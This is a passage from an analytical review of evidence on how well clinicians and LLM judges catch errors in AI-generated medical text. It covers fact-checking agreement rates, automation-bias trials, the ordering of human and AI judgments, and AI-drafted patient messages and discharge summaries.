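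Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other up to 88.5% of the time. They suggest VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task. But the comparison favors VeriFact, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's opinion. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three pairs disagree but only one of the three clinicians disagrees with the majority, so clinicians disagree with the majority about half as often as with each other.

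The table applies this correction to the model-written summaries. VeriFact's separate results for sentences and single claims come from *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026).

| | Clinicians with each other | Clinicians with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact's best result with the combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | About 92% | 92.7% |
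| Single claims | 88.5% | About 94% | 88.8% |

The estimate slightly favors the clinicians, since each one's vote helped form the majority. Even so, VeriFact seems about as good as one clinician at checking sentences and possibly worse at checking single claims.

Agreement was far lower, at 34.0%, on model-written claims that at least one clinician had marked as not supported. A two-to-one vote counts as 33% agreement, so all three clinicians could only rarely have agreed that a claim lacked support. The human verdicts used in the test are therefore least reliable for the claims a checker is meant to find.

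Some disagreement probably comes from vague claims. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026), a study of how clinical experts verify health claims from social media, reports that the claims were often underspecified, that experts had difficulty connecting them to clinical trials, and that the verdicts were inherently subjective. Claims in a medical record are usually more specific, but "the patient improved" could still be true of the patient's blood pressure but not their kidney function.

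### How well LLM judges agree with physicians

According to Genovese and colleagues, LLM judges agree with clinicians most on concrete questions. In one study they review, three experts rated each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and five models from 2023 and 2024 rated the same answers. The table shows how often, on average, the models matched the experts.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with experts |
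|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

The highest agreement figures overstate how well the models detect serious faults, because such faults were rare. If 3% of answers contain dangerous advice, a judge that approves every answer will agree with the experts 97% of the time without detecting any of it. The researchers therefore also wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus. The models flagged almost all of them, which is better evidence that they can recognize false statements.

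The low score for missing content is a serious weakness because omissions are common in medical answers. Telling the judge what to look for may help. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts that a hospital summary should contain, and several models voted on whether each fact was there. The models' verdicts had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But a clinician has to write the list for each case, so the method suits an answer bank better than live replies.

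In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists agreed with an automated scorer on 93.1% of 245 judgments about cancer treatment. Both accepted all of its "incorrect" verdicts, but one disagreed with about 5% of its "correct" verdicts and the other with 15%. Wrongly approving an answer is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it gives the clinician less reason to look closely.

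Older models did much worse in Agarwal, Jin and colleagues' *MEDHALU* (2026), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, models from 2022 and 2023. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write deliberately faulty answers to about three-quarters of 2,077 health questions. Thirty people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 laypeople then looked for hallucinations in a sample of 500. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faulty and sound answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

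| | Questions based on health articles | Questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine | Questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with an expert's reasons | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

GPT-4 did no better than laypeople on two of the three sets. But the experts looked things up on medical websites, while the models relied only on their training. GPT-4 improved when given an expert's reasons, but this requires an expert to check the answer first. The paper also reports near-perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels (a kappa of 0.83), which is hard to reconcile with the experts' accuracy of 59% to 81%. The results are therefore weak evidence about current AI judges, especially those that can search for sources.

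### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

GPT-3.5 missed many of the faults in MedHalu's faulty answers, even though it had written them. GPT-4 hadn't written the answers and scored almost the same, so GPT-3.5's misses could equally well come from a lack of medical knowledge or from an inability to recognize its own errors.

The model that writes an answer and the model that checks it will probably still share errors. If both were trained on the same outdated web pages, both may apply the old creatinine rule for metformin. Models used as judges may also rate text higher when it resembles their own. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the human ones. If two checks each miss half of the errors, together they could miss a quarter or still miss half, depending on how much their misses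 overlap.

Asking the same model again does little to reduce the overlap. When Vladika and colleagues combined several verdicts from one model, given the same instructions each time, the detection rate fell.

A different model may have learned different facts and misread different passages. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* tested a panel of five models on summaries of cancer research. The panel wrongly accepted fewer claims as more models took part. It agreed best with human experts (kappa 0.67) when four of the five models had to accept a claim. The experts agreed less with each other (kappa 0.36 to 0.43). However, in a study of record summaries that Genovese and colleagues review, single judges with good instructions or extra training were more reliable than a panel.

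Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they may still make the same errors. Researchers could measure how often this happens with *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, a dataset that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released in 2026. It contains verdicts from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models on the same claims, alongside the clinicians' verdicts.

Checking with a different model doesn't help when the source is outdated, as with the pre-2016 metformin label, so someone has to supply a newer source. Vladika and colleagues found that running a new search for each claim improved both the detection rate and the share of flags that were correct. But their system searched the same collection each time, so an outdated guideline in it could have caused errors in both the answer and the check.

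A fixed rule doesn't depend on a model's training. A calculator that uses the patient's eGFR will flag 2,000 mg of metformin no matter how confidently the answer is worded. But the rule can be outdated too, and a programmer who used the old label would have built its error into every check.

The software would have to start from the patient's record instead of the answer to catch the missing advice about the CT scan. A rule could look for a planned scan with contrast dye whenever an answer mentions metformin, but someone would have to think of that combination, and every other one that matters, in advance.

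## How many errors clinicians catch in controlled experiments

Clinicians have to find the errors that software misses, and atomic fact-checking missed about half of the false claims on new questions. To measure how many errors clinicians find, researchers give them text containing errors that the researchers planted or that experts identified beforehand.

The better experiments also measure how often reviewers reject correct text, because a reviewer who rejects every answer detects 100% of errors but is no more useful than one who accepts every answer.

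### Checking finished text

Four experiments used tasks close to checking a draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes one by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which primary care physicians reviewed draft replies to patients. Ashoo describes a study of junior clinicians that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested general practice trainees from four Chinese hospitals. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a survey at four German hospitals, where doctors read summaries in the style of research papers.

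| Participants | What they reviewed | Errors they caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | 18 draft replies to patients, 4 of them faulty | About 33% |
| Junior clinicians | Medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters | 15.8% |
| 137 general practice trainees | ChatGPT-4o's answers to exam questions, half of them faulty | 26% |
| 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons | 4 abstracts each, written by GPT-5, half of them false | 42.5% (they would not act on them) |

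Biro and colleagues' experiment most resembled ordinary work, because the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. The four faulty drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed the problem in each faulty draft. Given the average, not many more than 13 can have missed it in any one draft, so a single unusually subtle error doesn't explain the low result. In the accompanying survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

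The junior clinicians did worst, and 13% of them found no hallucinations. They also didn't detect more hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher, so this study gives no reason to think that clinicians missed mainly trivial errors, which would make a low detection rate matter less.

The experiment with general practice trainees is the most informative about how reviewers go wrong. Senior doctors first identified the faulty answers among ChatGPT-4o's responses to a 2024 qualifying exam. Trainees then marked a selection of the responses as correct, incorrect or uncertain, working in groups so that nobody could look anything up. The typical trainee accepted 86% of the sound answers and 74% of the faulty ones. The abstract reports 55% accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but that figure also counts the sound answers trainees accepted. A trainee who marked everything "correct" would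 have scored 50%.

The paper also reports d′, a measure of how well reviewers can tell sound answers from faulty ones. It is *z*(share of sound answers accepted) − *z*(share of faulty answers accepted), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If reviewers accept 86% of sound answers and 74% of faulty ones, d′ is 1.08 − 0.64, or 0.44, close to the paper's reported average of 0.39. A reviewer who couldn't tell the two apart would score 0, and one who accepted 90% of sound answers and 10% of faulty ones would score 2.56.

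Answers the trainees approved were only slightly less likely to be faulty than unreviewed ones. Of ChatGPT-4o's 386 exam answers, 87 (22.5%) were wrong or had a faulty explanation. If the trainees had reviewed all 386 in the same way, about 20% of the answers they accepted would still have been faulty. They were also least accurate on the clinical cases, where checking was most needed because the senior doctors judged only 44.2% of ChatGPT-4o's answers to be right.

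The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which could mean questionnaires with perfect scores or questionnaires from trainees who ticked "correct" every time. Either way, including them would change the average accuracy by less than two points.

The German doctors caught fewer errors than the raw result suggests. They declined to act on 17 of 40 false abstracts, but also on 9 of 40 true ones, perhaps because the finding didn't seem worth acting on. We can adjust for this by assuming that reviewers who reject a share *s* of sound texts would reject the same share of faulty texts without noticing the fault. If they reject a share *f* of the faulty texts in total, they recognize roughly (*f* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the errors. That gives about 26% for the German doctors and 14% for the Chinese trainees.

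Even the 26% is uncertain. The German doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.85. The interval includes 1, which would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

### Relying on advice that is sometimes wrong

When doctors ask a model for help with a diagnosis rather than grade its answers, researchers measure the harm from wrong advice by how often the doctors' own conclusions are right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources.

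Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group graded the work.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

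The second column understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of those cases had no errors. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of them may never have seen the bad advice, since only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

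Physicians in the control group received correct AI advice, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the help they got rather than harm from the flawed advice. A physician who recognized a flawed recommendation and ignored it would still have had to solve the case alone. The trial would have needed a third group without AI to separate the two effects.

Other experiments do make this comparison, and they suggest that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomized 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate than no explanation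 did, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, says the researchers concluded that false explanations did more harm than correct ones did good for novices doing this task.

Novices have little knowledge to check an explanation against, so the effect is probably smaller for experienced doctors. But a hospital cannot assume that adding explanations to a model's answers is harmless.

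### Automation bias and lack of knowledge

A reviewer may miss an error because of automation bias or because they don't know enough to recognize it. The experiment with Chinese trainees can't separate these causes, since a trainee who accepted a wrong answer may have already believed it.

The trial in Pakistan does better because random assignment should have given both groups about the same medical knowledge, so the difference between them came from the advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, went further and made medical knowledge irrelevant by inventing a disease and a drug. They used Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, to recruit people who said they were doctors. The first of their two experiments had 105 usable participants, who averaged 13 years' experience.

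Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 for both groups.

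| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled lowly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Doctors' average rating of its effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |

The doctors withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low" label. On average, this would have meant between six and seven fewer recoveries per doctor. After seeing all 60 outcomes, they still rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability.

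The ratings suggest how this happened. Doctors were almost exactly right about the patients with the "low" label and far too optimistic about the others. Because they trusted the label, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. That left only about three untreated, so the doctors had little chance to learn that some patients would have recovered anyway. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realize that either.

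The same could happen to a clinician reviewing text. A reviewer who believes a draft has no reason to open its sources, and without opening them will rarely find out that the draft was wrong. Vinas and colleagues also found that doctors who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more than other doctors did, so picking skeptical reviewers might not help much.

The experiment is a limited model of clinical work because it used labels instead of written answers, and the doctors knew nothing else about the patients. Without information about symptoms or medical history, it was reasonable for the doctors to rely on the label at first, but they were wrong to keep relying on it.

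Knowledge of the subject also helps clinicians catch errors. *Integrating AI into clinical education* cites research on skin lesions in which general practitioners who knew dermatology were better at rejecting an AI's wrong diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a similar pattern with mammograms. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the latter were wrong in more than half of the cases. A hospital would therefore gain something by sending each answer to a specialist in its subject, though specialists are the hardest reviewers to find.

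### Fluent writing, time and missing information

People often blame missed errors on the model's fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this explanation as plausible but reports that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. A direct test would give doctors the same false claim in polished and in clumsy language.

In the German survey, doctors couldn't have used the writing to tell true abstracts from false ones, because both received almost the same average ratings for structure (3.23 for true and 3.20 for false) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43). Doctors gave higher ratings for structure, precision and accuracy to the abstracts they would act on. Yesil takes this to mean that polished writing tricked them. But a doctor who already believes an abstract will probably also rate it as accurate and precise, so the ratings can't show whether the writing caused the belief. Grammar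 made no difference, which is some evidence that smooth sentences aren't enough to persuade a doctor, although GPT-5's grammar presumably varied very little.

The trial with medical students is better evidence that a plausible explanation can mislead, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. But a plausible explanation contains reasons as well as good prose, and the students may have been responding to the reasons.

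Lack of time can't be the whole explanation for missed errors. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, much longer than most doctors could spend on a draft message. Among the Chinese trainees, those who answered faster tended to be stricter. But none of these experiments gave some participants more time than others, so we don't know how much extra time would help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to check. If so, reviewers might catch more errors with a quotation next to each claim than with twice as much time and a list of references.

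These experiments provide the least evidence about omissions. Biro and colleagues included harmful omissions among their four faulty drafts, but PcMED Project's figures combine them with factual errors. The other three text-checking experiments tested detection of false content. Their detection rates may well overstate how often clinicians catch omissions, because a false statement gives the reader something to doubt.

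In the metformin example, a reviewer who noticed that the FDA document doesn't set the 1,000 mg dose would count as having found an error, but the man could still go to his CT scan without being told to stop the drug. To measure how often clinicians miss such omissions, researchers would have to remove one necessary instruction from an otherwise sound answer and count how many clinicians ask for it.

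### Training and access to references

The trial in Pakistan can't show whether AI training and standard medical resources affect automation bias, because every physician in both groups had taken the training and could use the resources. Ashoo concludes from the trial that they made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done much worse.

The trial does show that this kind of training isn't sufficient. Clinicians learned what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Training might work better if clinicians reviewed drafts with planted errors and then learned which ones they had missed, but none of these experiments tested that.

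Practice with AI seems to make people more suspicious, but that doesn't necessarily make them better reviewers, because stricter reviewers also reject more good answers. In one study, Chinese trainees who used AI often were much more likely to apply strict or neutral standards (odds ratio 10.4), but only 8% of the trainees, about 11 people, used it frequently in academic research. The paper's abstract and results section contradict each other on whether familiarity with AI made trainees stricter or more lenient, so we can't conclude from it whether teaching them about AI would help.

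The evidence on references is just as incomplete. The trainees couldn't look anything up and the physicians in Pakistan could, but the two groups also differed in experience and did different tasks. Nobody has used these data to show how many physicians opened a reference when the advice was wrong. Access to references helps only readers who already have doubts. In the trial by Adams, Marx and others, links from claims to guidelines raised clinicians' trust, but the trial did not show whether such links lead clinicians to doubt the claims that are wrong.

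Yesil proposes that hospitals require clinicians to check summaries against the original study data before using them. Clinicians would then check summaries whether or not they doubted them, but this would take up much of the time the summaries were meant to save. A less time-consuming rule might require checks only for claims that would change treatment.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

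*Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026), an opinion piece in the BMJ, argues that clinicians should reach their own judgment before AI's answer can sway them, and then use AI to challenge that judgment. Its main concern is junior clinicians, who may lack the experience to notice a flawed assumption and may never gain it if they always start from the model's answer.

In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who saw an AI model's analysis before answering with physicians who saw it afterward, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to collaborate. Twenty-seven physicians read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources, then entered their answers into the system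 and could revise them. In both groups, the model also compared the two analyses and pointed out where they differed.

Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used AI as a second opinion and 85% when they used AI first. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that affect patients most.

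The researchers hadn't planted any errors, so this result seems to be only weak evidence against deciding first. The model scored 87% by itself, so physicians who relied on it usually got good advice. Deciding first should help when the model is wrong, but the trial wasn't designed to test that. It gives only limited evidence about the risk that the model's advice makes decisions worse. After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the model's analysis, their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

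A fair test would combine this design with the one from Pakistan, randomizing whether the advice is correct and whether clinicians see it before or after making their own decision. If deciding first lowers accuracy by a few points when the model is right but raises it by thirty when the model is wrong, the better order depends on how often the model is wrong.

### Models that copy the clinician

If clinicians decide first and then share their opinion with the model, the model may repeat it. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases, where the model had already received the physician's answers, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. Physicians would naturally feel reassured to see their own diagnoses in the list, even if the model was only repeating them.

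*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The versions differed partly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each model first analyzed the case alone. In separate runs, it also received notes from a simulated clinician and an instruction to do its own analysis. The "expert" notes included the correct diagnosis. The misleading notes left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take, some of them harmful.

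Expert notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the gain overstates the benefit, because a model could improve its score just by copying the expert's list. Copying doesn't help a clinician who already has the right answer.

The averages combine models with very different results. Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points. GPT-5's score fell by 10.4 points without reasoning, but by between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and the scores of the Gemini 3 Pro versions that used reasoning barely fell.

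The models were worse at rejecting harmful recommendations. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8%, GPT-5 with high reasoning 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11.1%. A model can therefore keep the right diagnosis on its list and still endorse a dangerous next step.

Lopez and colleagues found two measures that reduced the copying. The first, running the same case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, lowered the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. The second, telling the model that the clinician was unsure, recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models they tried and kept the benefit of expert notes. Doctors could easily adopt the second measure, though they would have to express doubt even when they felt none.

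A simpler arrangement would be for the software to save the clinician's view first, let the model answer without seeing it, and then compare the two, so that neither answer could influence the other. The second-opinion group in Everett and colleagues' trial came close to this, except that the model received the physicians' answers before giving its own.

The same idea could help with reviewing drafts, though nobody in these experiments tried it. Before opening the answer about metformin, a doctor could take 20 seconds to note what it should cover, such as the dose, the next kidney test and the scan. Looking for each item in the answer should then make omissions much easier to see. This is the method I would most like to see tested with reviewers who have the patient's record open.

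### Why two opinions may not cancel each other's errors

A paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's errors add to each other, according to Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians. The paper disputes the usual expectation, among people who propose combining doctors and models, that each will catch the other's mistakes.

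A doctor and a model could make the same mistake because the doctor accepts the model's error, as in the Pakistan experiment, or because the model accepts the doctor's, as in the tests with misleading notes. Suppose a doctor misses the diagnosis in 25% of cases and a model in 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it in only 5% of cases. If the model's miss rate rose to 50% whenever it had read a doctor's mistaken notes, both would miss it in 12.5%. They would also agree in many of those cases, so nobody would have a reason to look further.

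Agreement between a doctor and a model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who haven't spoken, unless the software has kept the doctor's and the model's opinions separate. This isn't a reason for doctors to work alone, since physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did better with the model than without it, whether they or the model answered first.

### How ordinary practice differs

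Most of these experiments used invented patients, and several used students or junior doctors. In practice, an experienced doctor who knows the patient might notice that a draft doesn't fit, and real consequences might make people more careful. But study participants have usually set aside time for the task and don't have patients waiting. It isn't clear whether clinicians would catch more or fewer errors in practice than in these experiments.

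Most of the models were old. The junior clinicians, the Chinese trainees and the physicians in Pakistan were all given text from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but I expect reviewers would catch a smaller share of those that remain, because obvious mistakes are the easiest for developers to eliminate.

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be in a usable product. Half of the items were faulty in the Chinese and German experiments, and the group given flawed advice in Pakistan received it in half of its cases. Even Biro and colleagues put errors into 22% of their drafts. Reviewers who rarely see a bad answer are probably less suspicious, so detection rates could be lower in everyday work.

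Biro and colleagues' result rests on only four faulty drafts, and the trial in Pakistan used only three flawed cases. Recruiting more doctors would show more precisely how often doctors miss those particular errors, but the rate could be quite different for other errors. To measure how often its own reviewers catch errors, a hospital would need to plant many errors of the kinds its model makes, spread them thinly among ordinary drafts, and stop any that reviewers missed from reaching patients.

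## Clinician review in everyday care

A hospital can also measure error detection without planting errors, by finding those its model makes in ordinary use and counting how many remain after review. Researchers in a pediatric emergency department did this in a trial they posted on medRxiv, a medical preprint site, in October 2026.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two kinds of discharge document. Doctors assembled the first kind from standard templates, as usual. For the second, a language model on the hospital's own computers drafted the document, and a doctor edited and signed off on it. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

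| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts that doctors edited | 48 of 58 | 83% |
| Unsupported additions that doctors removed | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Wrong expansions of abbreviations that doctors corrected | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Final records with a seriously consequential discrepancy (both groups) | 0 of 117 | 0% |

An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the child's chart. A wrong expansion occurs when the model spells out a doctor's shorthand incorrectly. For example, "NAD" can stand for "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress", and either would make sense in most notes.

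Doctors probably noticed the additions because an invented detail conflicts with what they remember of the visit. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it appears where the doctor expects a phrase of that kind. The samples are small, but the gap is probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations).

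Across both types, doctors fixed 24 of 44 errors (55%), while reviewers in the four text-checking experiments caught 16% to 43%. The emergency doctors had presumably just treated the child, so they knew details that reviewers could not know about an invented patient. Neither count includes omissions.

None of the 58 AI-assisted records had a serious discrepancy, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The 20 errors that remained after review happened to be minor, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation in a drug order could be serious. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

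### Why counting edits doesn't measure detection

A high number of edits does not prove that doctors are reading carefully. In the pediatric trial, doctors edited 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place. Hospitals may still be tempted to treat a high count as proof because software can easily count edits.

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from an edit count, because it doesn't show how many errors a draft contained or how many the doctor removed. For example, a draft counts as edited if a doctor softens the greeting and moves a paragraph, whether or not it contains a wrong dose.

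Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's unedited output with the final record. Someone also has to check both versions against the patient's chart, because an error the doctor overlooked appears in both.

How much a draft is edited also depends heavily on the doctor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of 7,545 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched, but one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%.

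Some of that spread comes from specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% and family doctors 8.3%. But the software probably didn't write notes 36 times worse for one physician than for another, so much of the difference must come from personal style and patience. The figures don't show whether the physician at 1.9% was careless or content with the wording.

### Draft replies to patients' messages

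AI-drafted replies to patient messages have the longest record of use in everyday care. Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and several health systems have connected GPT-4 to Epic, a widely used patient records system, to draft the replies. The clinician sees the draft below the patient's message and chooses whether to start from it or from a blank reply.

Two pilots published in 2024 tested AI-drafted replies to patient messages. At Stanford, 162 clinicians had access to drafts for five weeks and used 20% of them on average. They spent no less time on messages, but their scores for workload and exhaustion improved. The University of California San Diego pilot examined 10,679 replies. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals AI enhances physician-patient communication* (2024) calls it the first randomized prospective evaluation. Physicians with drafts spent longer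 reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In examples from the study, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies of AI-drafted responses, seven of them in live record systems. They reported average use of no more than 20% in the pilots. In one pilot that generated 21,323 drafts, average use was 12%. Another recorded 17.5% at first and 35.8%, above the reported limit, in a follow-up that added 17 nurses. Clinicians in that second pilot used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. A later review by Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, describes the need to edit drafts before sending them as nearly universal.

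In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, refining the model's instructions raised use of its drafts from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. But the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave clinicians more text to look at for no benefit.

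In the same study, drafts shortened the time patients waited for an answer by 6.76%. Most of that wait is time when nobody is working on the message, so a shorter wait doesn't mean clinicians did less work. TechTarget quotes researchers who estimated that reading a draft could add 135% to the time a clinician spends on a message, even if the clinician doesn't use the draft. The researchers couldn't be certain that clinicians had read the drafts they didn't use.

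A Dutch hospital timed the steps separately. The table shows median times in seconds from *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Because these are medians, the times in a row don't add up.

| | Before starting the reply | Writing the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept less than 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

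Clinicians who kept a fair amount of the draft took 19 seconds longer to start their reply but spent 14 seconds less writing it, and their total time didn't differ significantly. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 75 words in 19 seconds. That leaves almost no time to compare the draft with the patient's record, although some clinicians may have done that while writing. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for simple messages.

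### What clinicians change in message drafts

Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarizes research by Poursoltan and colleagues on the time physicians spend on different edits. Edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but physicians corrected scheduling details so often that those edits took the most time in total. Giving the model access to the appointment calendar could therefore reduce a hospital's editing time considerably, even if it removed no medical errors.

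Medical problems in AI-drafted replies to patients often come from missing context. A Dartmouth-led team analyzed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that drafts often lacked the clinical context a reply needed, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes Burdick, who is developing a messaging tool with the lab. Physicians who work with Burdick say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. But Burdick thinks that someone who has to change 75% of a draft might be better off starting from scratch, and guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians change less than 30%. That target is sensible for saving time but would be risky as a safety target, because the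 easiest way for physicians to reach it is to correct less.

Low use offers some protection, because a clinician who ignores a bad draft prevents the error, as does one who corrects it. This could matter, since in one simulated study that Hu and colleagues review, about 7% of unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. But clinicians also ignore drafts because they are too long, too polite or not worth the trouble, so the fifth they use may not be the safest.

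None of the seven live studies reports a detection rate. Researchers measured use, editing, time, opinions and draft quality, but not how many faulty statements clinicians sent on to patients. The closest figure still comes from the simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors.

### Approval and accuracy in discharge summaries

Discharge summaries are longer than messages and take more work to write, so a draft could save more effort. They also go to the patient's own doctor, who may have no other account of what happened in the hospital.

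Researchers at Imperial College London compared AI and clinician summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays. GPT-4o mini wrote summaries for about half of the stays from the electronic record, and the other half kept their original clinician-written summaries. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries assessed them without knowing which were AI-written. They would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

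When clinicians approve a document, they judge it good enough to sign. Their approval doesn't establish that every statement is correct, and the same study shows how widely approval and correctness can differ. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports the doctors' ratings of the possible harm from missing or incorrect information.

| | AI summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
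|---|---|---|
| Approved with minor changes or none | 92% | 70% |
| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm in requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

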